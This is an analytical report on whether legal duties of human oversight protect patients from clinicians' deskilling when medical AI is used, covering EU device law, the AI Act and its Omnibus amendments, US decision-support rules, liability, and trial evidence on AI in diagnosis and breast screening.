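*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) presents a deliberately minimal model of the feedback between reliance on AI and skill loss. This feedback can be strong enough to create two stable outcomes, so that similar groups end up with very different levels of AI use. In this model, preserving enough practice during AI-assisted work removes the split. The paper acknowledges that AI which actively supports learning could weaken or even reverse the link between AI use and skill loss.

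### A model of liability

Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* is about contracts, not error detection. Clients who buy AI-assisted expert work cannot see whether the firm selling it still employs people who could catch the AI's mistakes. The firm could signal that it still has such people by promising to pay if the work fails. Because clients cannot always prove a failure, the promised payment has to exceed their loss. If they can prove 85% of failures, the payment must be at least 1.18 times the loss.

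Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that large. Bauer argues that they would enforce it only if they saw a human capability worth protecting, while firms would maintain that capability only if they expected courts to enforce the payment. A legal system could therefore get stuck with neither the capability nor the enforcement.

A proof checker has verified the core of the mathematics, but the assumptions are much less secure. Bauer assumes that oversight skill decays when the AI is good, and draws the parameters from legal sources and earlier modelling of his or her own, not from data on contracts or overseers. The more hopeful outcome requires courts to treat maintaining human skill as a legitimate interest in its own right, and Bauer knows of no court that has done so. Because the model assumes that skill decays and does not describe how overseers detect errors, it cannot support the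 second or third premise. At most, it gives a reason to doubt that private contracts will protect oversight skill where the law does not.

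## Medical device law and the dispute over where oversight duties belong

The AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, but the EU's device laws already do. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software comes under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021. The In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) took effect a year later and covers tests on samples from the body, including software that reads pathology slides. The argument's fourth premise, that the legal duties neither measure nor prevent the erosion of skill, has to hold for these laws too. Whether it holds also depends on an unresolved political dispute over whether AI devices should stay under the AI Act's main high-risk rules or come under device law alone.

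### What device law already requires

MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025) is the official but not legally binding guidance on how the laws apply together. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, endorsed it jointly with the EU's AI Board.

Device law places almost all of its duties on the manufacturer, who must manage risks throughout the device's life. The manufacturer must first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and then give users safety information, an order much like the one in Article 9 of the AI Act. A manufacturer whose CADe software misses flat adenomas therefore has to try to improve the software before relying on a warning in the manual. The guidance treats human oversight as one of these ways of controlling risk.

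The manufacturer must also reduce use errors as far as possible, taking into account what users know and whether they need training. This is probably the closest device law comes to addressing deskilling. A manufacturer may design its software for doctors with years of unassisted practice, but over time fewer of the doctors using it may have that practice, partly because of the software. On a generous reading, the manufacturer has to plan for this change if it is foreseeable. However, usability tests normally involve people using the device, so they can show whether a doctor notices and understands a green square, but not how well the doctor searches when the software is off.

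Instructions for use must explain what the device is for, how it works and what its limits are. The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation to show with clinical evidence that the output is accurate, reliable and clinically relevant for the intended patients. For CADe, the natural evidence is a trial that compares detection with and without the software. Such a trial measures unassisted performance in the control group, but need not measure it again after the doctors have used the software for a year.

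Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must keep collecting data on its safety and performance, and published studies are one source. The maker of ENDO-AID therefore has good reason to consider the Polish study, in which unassisted adenoma detection fell after doctors started using that product. The maker could reply that the software was switched off when those adenomas were missed, so the device did not miss them. Device law does not clearly settle whether that argument would hold. If researchers produce evidence of deskilling, however, the law does provide a way for it to change a product's instructions.

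### What the AI Act adds

According to the MDCG guidance, device law covers the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address those specific to AI. Both device law and the AI Act will therefore apply to high-risk AI devices, although manufacturers can build the Act's requirements into their existing quality and risk-management systems.

Much of what the AI Act adds for manufacturers concerns training data, logs and transparency. Device law requires a device to be safe and work as intended, and Article 14 adds that a person must be able to understand, override and stop it. The guidance adds that manufacturers must validate human oversight as well as accuracy and robustness, but it does not explain how. A demanding notified body could therefore ask a CADe manufacturer for evidence that doctors still find unmarked polyps while the software is running, while a lenient one might accept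 evidence that the off switch works.

More power to intervene is not always safer. In the guidance's example, a surgeon supervises a highly autonomous robot. The software should not let the surgeon interrupt a critical part of the operation if doing so would leave the patient at risk. The manufacturer has to decide in its risk assessment where those parts begin and end. If surgeons' manual skills decline, interrupting becomes more dangerous, so the manufacturer might reasonably allow it less often. That could leave surgeons with even less practice.

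The AI Act's largest addition is the hospital's duty under Article 26 to assign competent, trained overseers, which has no counterpart in the MDR. The MDR defines a "user" as any health professional or lay person who uses a device, and the guidance warns against equating this with the AI Act's "deployer". In a hospital colonoscopy, the doctor is the user and the hospital is the deployer.

National law fills part of the gap. Germany's ordinance on operating medical devices, for example, allows only people with the necessary training, or knowledge and experience, to use them, so a German hospital would have some duty of this kind even without the AI Act. But such rules vary between countries and were written for devices in general, so a doctor can be fully qualified to operate CADe software and still be poor at catching its errors.

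Another exception covers software that a hospital develops and uses itself. The MDR lets health institutions make their own devices without involving a notified body, under certain conditions, and the guidance's table classes these in-house devices as not high-risk. A university hospital that built its own polyp detector would not be subject to Articles 14 and 26, although its doctors could lose as much skill as those who use a commercial product.

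### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, which includes the MDR and IVDR, the high-risk duties apply alongside the product law. For products covered by Section B, which includes laws on aircraft and cars, the only parts of the AI Act that apply are its classification rule, an article on testing in real-world conditions, and some closing provisions that mostly amend other laws.

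A move from Section A to Section B would therefore take medical devices out of nearly the whole Act. They would no longer be subject to Articles 14 and 26, the AI literacy duty, the fines or the patient's right to complain under Article 85. CADe software would still be classified as high-risk, but the classification would have very little legal effect.

The European Commission proposed this move on 16 December 2025 as part of a wider reform of device law. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it argued that applying both sets of rules could create overlaps and stifle innovation. The Commission would instead gain the power to add AI requirements to device law "where needed". When using that power for high-risk AI, it would have to take into account Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act.

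That section contains Articles 8 to 15, including the design duty in Article 14. Under the proposal, the Commission could therefore recreate the manufacturer's oversight duties in device law, though it would have no deadline for doing so. It would not have to consider the hospital's duties, because those are in Article 26, which is in Section 3.

The same proposal would relax device law. Manufacturers would update their safety reports less often, certificates would no longer expire after five years, inspectors could in some cases audit a manufacturer every two years, and some software would move to a lower risk class. These changes are less suited to deskilling, a risk that grows after sale and that a check before sale cannot detect, though they may be sensible for products that behave much the same way year after year.

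Some evidence suggests that device law does need simplifying. The Commission's evaluation found that the rules had improved safety but at high and often disproportionate cost, in an industry where about 90% of companies are small or medium-sized. The Commission estimated that the whole reform would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes targeted simplifications with no viable alternatives. That may be defensible for most of the package, but in an assessment the Commission would have had to examine what happens when hospitals lose duties that no other EU law gives them.

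### The case for one set of rules

Parliament took up the idea in its position on a different law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. On 26 March 2026 it voted to abolish Section A and move every law in it, including the MDR and IVDR, to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), a summary by a Portuguese innovation institute.

The industry association MedTech Europe supported this approach. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, it argued that the AI requirements would remain but would be assessed under device law "in their full clinical context". The association sees the MDR's own Annex I, which lists the safety and performance requirements for devices, as the natural place for rules on AI.

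This is a good argument when applied to the design of oversight. Whether CADe should show more marks or fewer depends on how many adenomas doctors find and how many harmless polyps they remove. Reviewers who already assess the clinical evidence can judge that better than reviewers working from a general AI checklist. A single assessment also avoids the risk that a manufacturer changes a display to satisfy one law and then has to reopen its approval under the other.

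The capacity of notified bodies is also a concern. Too few were ready when the stricter device laws took effect, and the EU had to extend the transition periods more than once. By December 2025 it had 51 notified bodies for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR. The Omnibus allows existing bodies to assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for devices begin, so these bodies will need a separate designation under the AI Act by then.

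The argument is weaker for hospitals. MedTech Europe wanted the new device rules to reflect Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Section 3 includes Article 26. But the MDR's Annex I sets requirements for devices, so a rule about how a hospital chooses and trains its staff has no obvious place there. Adding one would not remove any duplication either, because the MDR does not already impose such a rule.

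### The case for keeping the AI Act

Two days before Parliament's vote, three academics in health law and technology regulation argued against the move in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, calling it "a structural weakening of safeguards for medical AI".

Their most persuasive argument is that many of the risks of AI arise in clinical use, while device law focuses on manufacturers. They wrote that without duties on deployers, hospitals would not be required to integrate the software properly, monitor it or train staff, and clinicians would lack clear guidance on when to rely on AI and when to question it. This overstates the gap, because national rules already impose some requirements on hospitals. But the argument is especially strong for deskilling, because the hospital, rather than the manufacturer, decides how often doctors work without the software and is the only party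 that can readily measure how well they do.

They also objected to replacing existing safeguards with rules that the Commission might write later. MedTech Europe accepted that the transition could leave a gap. During that gap, a manufacturer might not know which oversight requirements its product had to meet, and an authority might be unable to enforce any.

The claim that the AI Act protects patients now is weaker. Health Action International wrote that safeguards must apply immediately and that keeping devices under the AI Act would ensure this. The European Union's Omnibus regulation has since postponed the duties for devices, and it includes a broad exemption for older systems. According to its recitals, if a single unit of a model is lawfully on the market before the duties begin, the manufacturer can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change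 significantly. Even a private hospital that buys an established CADe model in 2029 could therefore have no duties under Article 26.

The academics also doubted that the move would simplify anything, because it would scatter AI rules across many product laws. That is true of the AI Act as a whole, but a company that makes only medical devices might not mind.

### What the Omnibus settled

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, failed to agree on 28 April 2026 but reached a deal on 7 May. After pressure from Germany, they exempted machinery but not medical devices. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe said this was not the outcome it had sought, although it did get the later start date it wanted. Raposo (2026) was disappointed for a broader reason, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much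 of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem.

As a compromise on overlap, the final text requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 specifying where device law already gives protection equal to or better than the AI Act's. The Commission may limit the AI Act's requirements to that extent, but it must not reduce the overall level of protection. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), written before the text was public, predicted that the Commission would do this through implementing acts, but the regulation provides for delegated acts, which give Parliament more control. Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

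The Commission can use this procedure to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not Article 26, which contains the hospital's duties. Excluding Article 26 is sensible because the Commission can still remove real duplication for manufacturers, while the hospital's duties don't duplicate other requirements.

Article 14 is on the list, but the Commission would have trouble showing that device law fully replaces it. A stop button is a familiar protective measure, and the MDR's rules on risk control probably cover it well enough. But the MDR does not mention automation bias, and its general rule on use errors may or may not cover a doctor who stops searching because the system has flagged nothing. A partial limit on Article 14 would therefore be easier to justify than a complete one.

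Limiting the manufacturer's duties could still weaken the hospital's duties indirectly, because the hospital has to carry out the oversight measures in the manufacturer's instructions. If the Commission relaxed the manufacturer's duty to identify and describe those measures, hospitals would have fewer to carry out. They would still need competent overseers, but would have less guidance about what those overseers need to be competent at.

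Machinery is an example of a more careful move to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law that reflect Articles 8 to 15 and several duties on quality management, monitoring and incidents, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. This avoids much of the uncertainty in the Commission's plan for medical devices. But the list of provisions to reflect leaves out Article 26, so a factory that uses AI-controlled machinery will have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent overseer.

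### The health committee's vote in December 2026

The Omnibus did not end the dispute, because the Commission's reform of device law was still going through Parliament. Taylor Wessing (2026) predicted in May that lawmakers would decide how the two sets of rules fit together mainly through this reform. Oliver Schenk, the member of Parliament leading the work, published a draft report on 1 July with more than 130 amendments. When the public health committee discussed it two weeks later, some members wanted further simplification and others wanted to restore patient safety measures, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* (2026).

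The committee adopted its position on 3 December by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report based on the committee's press release, the committee wants to remove AI requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the MDR, and it asks the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices through delegated acts. It also wants to ensure that health institutions have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

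The second aim suggests that the committee has accepted part of the critics' case, namely that oversight depends on the institution as well as the product. Its effect would depend on the legal wording. Requiring hospitals to have competent overseers would preserve the core of Article 26, but requiring them to have an internal policy on oversight would be much weaker, because a hospital could comply by writing a document.

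The full Parliament is due to vote on the position in its session of 14 to 17 December, and negotiations with the Council can begin if it approves. If those negotiations produce a law before August 2028 that moves devices to Section B, Article 26 would never apply to a hospital's use of CADe.

The table compares where the main oversight duties would fall under each version.

| Version | Oversight designed into the device | Competent and trained overseers |
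|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, December 2025 | Manufacturer, if the Commission adds such rules to device law | No EU duty on the hospital; national law only |
| Parliament's position on the Omnibus, March 2026 | Manufacturer, mainly through device law | No duty on the hospital under the AI Act |
| Final Omnibus, July 2026 (current law) | Manufacturer from August 2028, except where the Commission finds device law equivalent | Hospital from August 2028, except for older models |
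| Health committee, December 2026 | Manufacturer, under AI rules tailored to devices | Some rules for health institutions, with their strength still to be settled |

In every version, the manufacturer remains the main party responsible for design, so the disagreement that matters most for deskilling is about the last column. The stakes are lower than the critics suggest, because Article 26 never expressly requires a hospital to test or maintain unassisted skill. Losing Article 26 would therefore remove the best legal argument that hospitals must do so, rather than an established safeguard.

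### The American test for decision-support software

In US law, the clinician's judgement instead helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not a device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies this test.

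CADe does not qualify, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. A more typical case is a program that reads a patient's record and suggests a treatment. To meet the condition, the developer should explain in plain language how the program produces its suggestions, what data and evidence they are based on, and what its limits are. The clinician also needs enough time to consider this information, so the exemption is poorly suited to emergencies.

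The test examines what the software shows and assumes that the reader can evaluate it. A doctor who knows the treatment options well might notice that a recommendation rests on a trial in much younger patients, but one who has accepted the program's suggestions for years may read the same explanation, understand it and still miss the problem. The program would pass in either case because its status depends on its intended use, not on its users' skill.

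The test therefore assumes that clinicians keep their skills, and this assumption has larger consequences than it does in the EU. Under the AI Act, the overseer deals with the risks that remain after a manufacturer has met the other requirements. In the US, the FDA does not review exempt software at all, partly because the clinician is able to check it. The test has no provision for bringing the software back under review if that ability fades.

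## Are the duties adequate in clinical practice?

The AI Act's oversight duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2028, so nobody can yet judge them by their results in hospitals. Lawyers, clinicians and researchers already disagree about whether the duties will protect patients. Some think the duties are adequate if hospitals apply them properly, while critics think they are too weak for a busy ward. Others, more radically, think the duties require the wrong thing, because a clinician who reviews every case may make an accurate system's results worse.

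### Enough, if hospitals apply them

The argument that the duties are adequate has three premises. Clinicians who are competent, trained and free to overrule a system can catch its errors. The law requires hospitals to assign such clinicians to oversee it. Where regulators do not check, professional rules and the threat of lawsuits give hospitals and doctors a reason to comply.

Much legal and official advice takes this view for granted, though few people defend it outright. *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that hospitals must ensure overseers' competence, training and authority, and advises manufacturers to keep designing for oversight even if the legislation changes. In November 2026, England's health service began inviting women to EDITH, a trial of AI in breast screening that will include nearly 700,000 women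 over three years. NHS England's clinical director for cancer promises in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that a specialist will still see every scan, but this protects women only if the specialist can find what the software misses.

Gaube and colleagues describe what thorough oversight might involve, using the example of software that reads CT scans of the head. The overseers need expertise in reading these scans and must recognise the AI's typical failures while working under time pressure. They may override the output, stop displaying it or escalate a case immediately. The hospital also lists ways its technology could fail, such as a scan never reaching the AI's server. A hospital that did all this would be much safer than one that only filed a training certificate, but it would still need a way to check whether its overseers have the expertise it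 has written down.

#### What liability adds

Liability is the main reason to hope that hospitals will do more than the Act specifies. As Sánchez explains, malpractice law treats doctors as negligent if they depart from the customary standard of care. There is no settled custom for AI yet. A doctor may therefore be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one.

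A September 2026 opinion article by Sokol in the *BMJ*, cited by Sánchez, reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors who misused AI. Sokol advises doctors to have, and record, a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than the fact that the system made it.

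This is good advice when the system recommends something, but it does little for an adenoma that computer-aided detection (CADe) software leaves unmarked.

Liability also has a more basic weakness as a protection against deskilling, because if courts compare doctors with their colleagues, a skill that a whole specialty loses will drop out of the standard of care. An endoscopist who can no longer find flat adenomas unaided would not look negligent if all their colleagues had lost the same skill. Courts can sometimes find a customary practice unreasonable, but to do that here, a judge would need evidence of what doctors could once do, and few hospitals collect it.

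### Too weak for a busy ward

Critics argue that many hospital wards lack enough time, staff or skill for oversight. The duties do not provide these resources or measure whether overseers catch errors. A hospital can therefore comply while errors still reach patients, and the clinician may take the blame.

The shortage of staff is easy to document. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, welcomes AI as "a second pair of eyes" but warns that more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiology workforce is due to retire by 2030, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. That workforce has grown by an average of only 2% in the past five years. Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist at Cambridge, puts the growth in imaging examinations at about 8% a year in NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*. If both are annual rates and continue, each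 radiologist's workload will double in about 12 years. (The two figures don't cover quite the same group, so this is only a rough guide.)

Gitau describes a similar tension in bone marrow analysis, where hospitals want AI because specialists are scarce, but the same shortage puts those specialists under time pressure, which makes them worse at checking the AI. Article 26 addresses this in principle by requiring hospitals to support their overseers. However, it does not specify how much time they should have for each case, and hospitals adopt such software partly to save time.

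The point about measurement is stronger. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) criticises official guidance for requiring human oversight while seldom explaining when people should check the system or how a hospital could tell whether those checks catch errors. Sánchez adds that a clinician can satisfy such requirements by countersigning a recommendation without reading it.

The Epic Sepsis Model is an example of oversight that failed without anyone noticing. The software was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could dismiss a false alarm but could not tell from single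 cases how badly the model performed overall. Better-trained clinicians would probably not have noticed either, so this failure needed an institutional remedy.

#### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall on the person nearest to a failing automated system, even though that person had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The Detroit officers disciplined by their department after a false facial recognition match are arguably an example.

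The AI Act's duties and fines fall on the manufacturer and the hospital rather than on an employed doctor, so the Act does not create a crumple zone by itself. The risk arises when it is combined with malpractice law and professional discipline. To prove compliance, a hospital would keep records showing that the doctor had the competence, training and authority to overrule the software. After a missed cancer, the same records would make the miss look like the doctor's fault. Gitau recommends that clinicians confirm an AI's recommendation before it enters the medical record. That may keep them alert, but it would also put a clinician's name to each of the AI's errors.

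In medicine, this is still mostly a prediction. The first English claims do not show who will bear the blame. The NHS normally pays such claims itself, although a referral to the General Medical Council concerns the doctor personally. According to Gitau, how clinician, developer and institution should share responsibility is an unresolved legal and philosophical question.

### Aimed at the wrong target

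The radical view can also be put as an argument:

1. For some clinical tasks, AI alone is at least as accurate as clinicians.
2. For those tasks, a clinician's review adds delay and can add errors, because clinicians sometimes overturn right answers.
3. An institution can monitor the system's results well enough to catch its failures.

Those tasks should therefore go to AI alone, under institutional monitoring.

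Some of the clearest support comes from breast screening. Fredrik Strand of the Karolinska Institute said in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* that AI can now "assist and replace" radiologists' reads of screening mammograms. In *AI Reads First*, Blackstone (2026), a physician, criticises two Pennsylvania radiologists who want AI to do their paperwork and leave the images to people, replying that paperwork never missed a cancer.

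The AI Act leaves some room for this view, because it does not require a person to approve every output. AESIA's stricter guidance and medical custom weigh against the view, and Gitau quotes the World Health Organization's principle that "the final decision should remain with humans".

#### Diagnosis from written cases

Microsoft published striking evidence for the first premise in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts from a patient's first complaint and chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36.1% for generalist physicians, and 80.3% of 325 emergency cases, against 46.8%. Its tests would have cost an estimated third to a half as much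 as the physicians'.

Most of this ability came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, diagnosed 78.9% of the hard cases correctly, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

An earlier version of the study, from 2025, compared the system with physicians who scored only 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those physicians had restricted access to textbooks and other ordinary resources. The new study partly addresses this objection by letting physicians use reference materials, but they still worked alone. UA.News notes that the comparison did not include the specialists or whole teams who usually handle such difficult cases.

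Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO got its information from another AI agent that looked up details in existing records. Someone had therefore already talked to the patient, examined them and written down what seemed to matter. A real patient may be confused, or may mention the crucial symptom only as they leave. The journal's cases also differ from those in a normal clinic, where most patients have common conditions and the doctor has to avoid ordering unnecessary tests.

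*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined the intermediate decisions of AI systems working through hospital cases step by step. Several AI judges graded these decisions, and each found at least one that was potentially unsafe in most of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, though they disagreed about how severe the harm would be. A score based only on the final diagnosis would have counted all those runs as successes.

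Researchers have begun to test AI models in conditions closer to clinical practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports a study from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, published in *Science* in April. Tanner adds that the model, OpenAI's o1-preview, matched or outperformed physicians in emergency triage scenarios, in recommending tests and in managing cases. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal treatment.

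#### Does the physician add anything?

Microsoft compared AI with physicians, so its results cannot show how well a physician would check the AI's diagnoses. Trials in which physicians worked with an AI are more relevant to the second premise.

Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In one, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In the other, by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. This trial also did not show that physicians with AI did better than AI alone.

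These results count against any rule that presumes a physician's review will improve an AI diagnosis. But the trials did not test oversight directly. In Goh's trial, physicians produced their own answers with a chatbot's help instead of approving or rejecting a finished diagnosis, and there were only six cases. Goh's team suggested that the physicians may have prompted the model badly, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations. Clinicians can also influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examined how the information a clinician gives a model affects its advice.

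Sánchez suggests that the physicians may have gained little because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one.

Human review can improve results even on a task where AI performs well. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in overnight recordings. Specialists with AI did not usually beat the AI alone at identifying individual arousals. But when they used a transparent AI as a quality check, they often beat the AI alone on the total counts that matter clinically. Whether human review helps can therefore depend on which result a hospital measures.

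#### Breast screening

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Europe, so a screening programme can replace one reader with AI or have fewer radiologists read some examinations. The table below gives Danish and German results from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, Spanish results from *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), and Swedish results from the MASAI trial. The Danish and German figures come from routine screening rather than randomised trials.

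| Programme | Role of the AI | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | Recalls or false alarms, without and with AI | Change in reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (105,934 women) | Sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two; marked findings | 5.0 and 6.4 | False alarms 1.5% in both groups (interim result) | −44% |
| Spain (31,301) | Cleared low-risk examinations alone; helped two radiologists read the rest | 6.3 and 7.3 | Recalls 4.8% and 5.5% | −64% |
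| Denmark | Assisted radiologists | 7.0 and 8.2 | False alarms 2.4% and 1.6% | −34% |
| Germany (463,094) | Assisted radiologists | 5.7 and 6.7 | Recalls 3.8% and 3.7% | Not given |

MASAI is the most convincing because it also counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Sánchez reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's test of being no worse. But ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that even low-risk examinations went to one radiologist. The trial therefore supports replacing a second reader but provides little evidence about removing the remaining one. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* makes the same distinction, describing the AI as decision support and "not as a substitute for the radiologist".

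Two other groups tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists who read each scan. Karin Dembrower's team in Stockholm did so in routine screening, and AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports that detection rose and recalls fell. In a Dutch study, one radiologist and AI detected more cancers than two radiologists, according to Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*.

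The Spanish trial comes closest to the radical proposal, because its AI strategy treated low-risk mammograms as normal without any radiologist reading them. For every 1,000 women, the strategy found one more cancer and recalled about seven more women for further tests. The extra recalls found cancers at roughly the same rate as recalls under standard reading, but the rise in recalls was too large to meet the trial's criterion for being no worse than standard reading. The extra cancers and recalls came from ordinary mammograms, while both rates stayed stable in tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the researchers want further work on the legal and safety questions before hospitals leave examinations unread.

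Strand and Dembrower's earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared all the relevant combinations and found AI alone on a par with two radiologists. The AI worked alone only in flagging mammograms, however. Radiologists then discussed the flagged cases and decided which women to recall. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. This may partly reflect the discussion, since the radiologists could have dismissed the AI's less convincing flags.

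Results also depend on the comparison. When radiologists read test sets, AI outperforms them, with a pooled score of 0.87 against 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *ESR Essentials*, which sets out the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, reports that AI does about as well as radiologists did in their original decisions on consecutive screening examinations. AI alone is therefore a serious option for screening, although it does not far exceed radiologists at their normal work.

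### When no one reads the case

Deskilling gives some unexpected support to the radical view that cases the software leaves unmarked should be left to AI. If overseers can no longer find what the software misses, their review of these cases protects few patients and exposes the overseers to blame. Leaving the cases to AI would at least be honest about the fact that the AI is doing the work. The objections to this view concern what a hospital loses when no person reviews those cases.

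Trials are too small to rule out rare failures. The main trial of an autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, included 900 people with diabetes. The AI detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, with no specialist checking its results on the spot. A kind of failure that never occurred among those 900 people could still affect as many as one in 300. For the Spanish trial of 31,301 women, the limit is about one in 10,000, which would still mean dozens of women in a programme the size of EDITH.

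The patient population can also change. Suppose a clinic moves the retinopathy system from a population where 20% have the disease to one where 5% do. Even if the system's accuracy stays the same, the share of referrals that are false alarms rises from 30% to 67%. New cameras or a different mix of patients could also lower its accuracy. An attentive doctor might notice one odd result, but a gradual decline would show only in the statistics, as with the sepsis model.

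Outages matter more on a ward than in screening. At the conference Tanner covered, Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is unavailable.

Delay is a weaker reason for removing clinicians from decisions than it may seem. Sánchez reports that in a trial at four stroke centres, software that detected blocked arteries and alerted the team shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes, while clinicians still made the decisions. The software saved time by working in parallel with them.

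#### A responsible human

Many patients may want a person to be responsible for their care even if that person doesn't make diagnoses more accurate. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) argues that no diagnosis from an autonomous system should be final and that a patient or clinician must be able to ask for human review before anyone acts on it. This would allow AI to handle most cases alone. The option to ask for review helps a patient who doubts a result, but not one who receives a false all-clear and has no reason to question it.

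Patient advocates have mostly pressed for stronger safeguards, as Health Action International did when it opposed moving medical devices out of the AI Act's main rules. EDITH will provide a little evidence about individual women's views, because they can opt out. But some will opt out because they dislike research, and every woman who stays in will still have a human reader, so the opt-out rate won't measure how many would accept AI alone.

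Companies that offer chatbots to patients have mostly kept clinicians involved. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that a physician has to rate each reply from Mo, Alan Health's chatbot, within 15 minutes. The paper also cites worries that chatbots without human oversight may underestimate how urgently patients need care. Mo's arrangement is careful but takes a lot of physicians' time, and a patient could act on bad advice within those 15 minutes.

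#### Who would notice the errors?

The third premise, that institutions can catch the system's failures, is the least secure. In the Spanish trial, radiologists also read every mammogram in the standard way, so they could find cancers in examinations that the AI had cleared. A programme that adopted the strategy would lose that check.

A screening programme could have radiologists reread a sample of the examinations the AI clears, but a small sample would contain few missed cancers. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, the AI clears 65,000 of them, and one in 2,000 of those has a cancer that a good radiologist would see. That makes about 32 missed cancers. Rereading 5% of the cleared examinations would probably find one or two, too few to tell whether a safe system had begun to miss twice as many. Interval cancers would reveal the difference, but only after a year or more. The rereaders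 would also need to be good at reading mammograms without AI, and by then few radiologists might get regular practice at it.

### Which view fits which task

Whether the duties are adequate in clinical practice depends on how easily a person can check the system's output, what happens to cases that nobody checks, and how soon people discover errors.

| Clinical task | View that fits best | Main reason |
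|---|---|---|
| Judging a marked polyp or a flagged mammogram | The duties are enough if hospitals apply them | The finding is in front of the clinician, and further tests can confirm it |
| Finding polyps that CADe leaves unmarked | The duties are too weak | The doctor is the only check, and no rule tests whether the doctor can do it |
| Acting on sepsis alerts and similar risk scores | The duties are too weak at the bedside | Only statistics across many patients reveal a bad model |
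| Screening for diabetic retinopathy | AI alone, with monitoring | The choice is narrow, and a specialist can examine those it refers |
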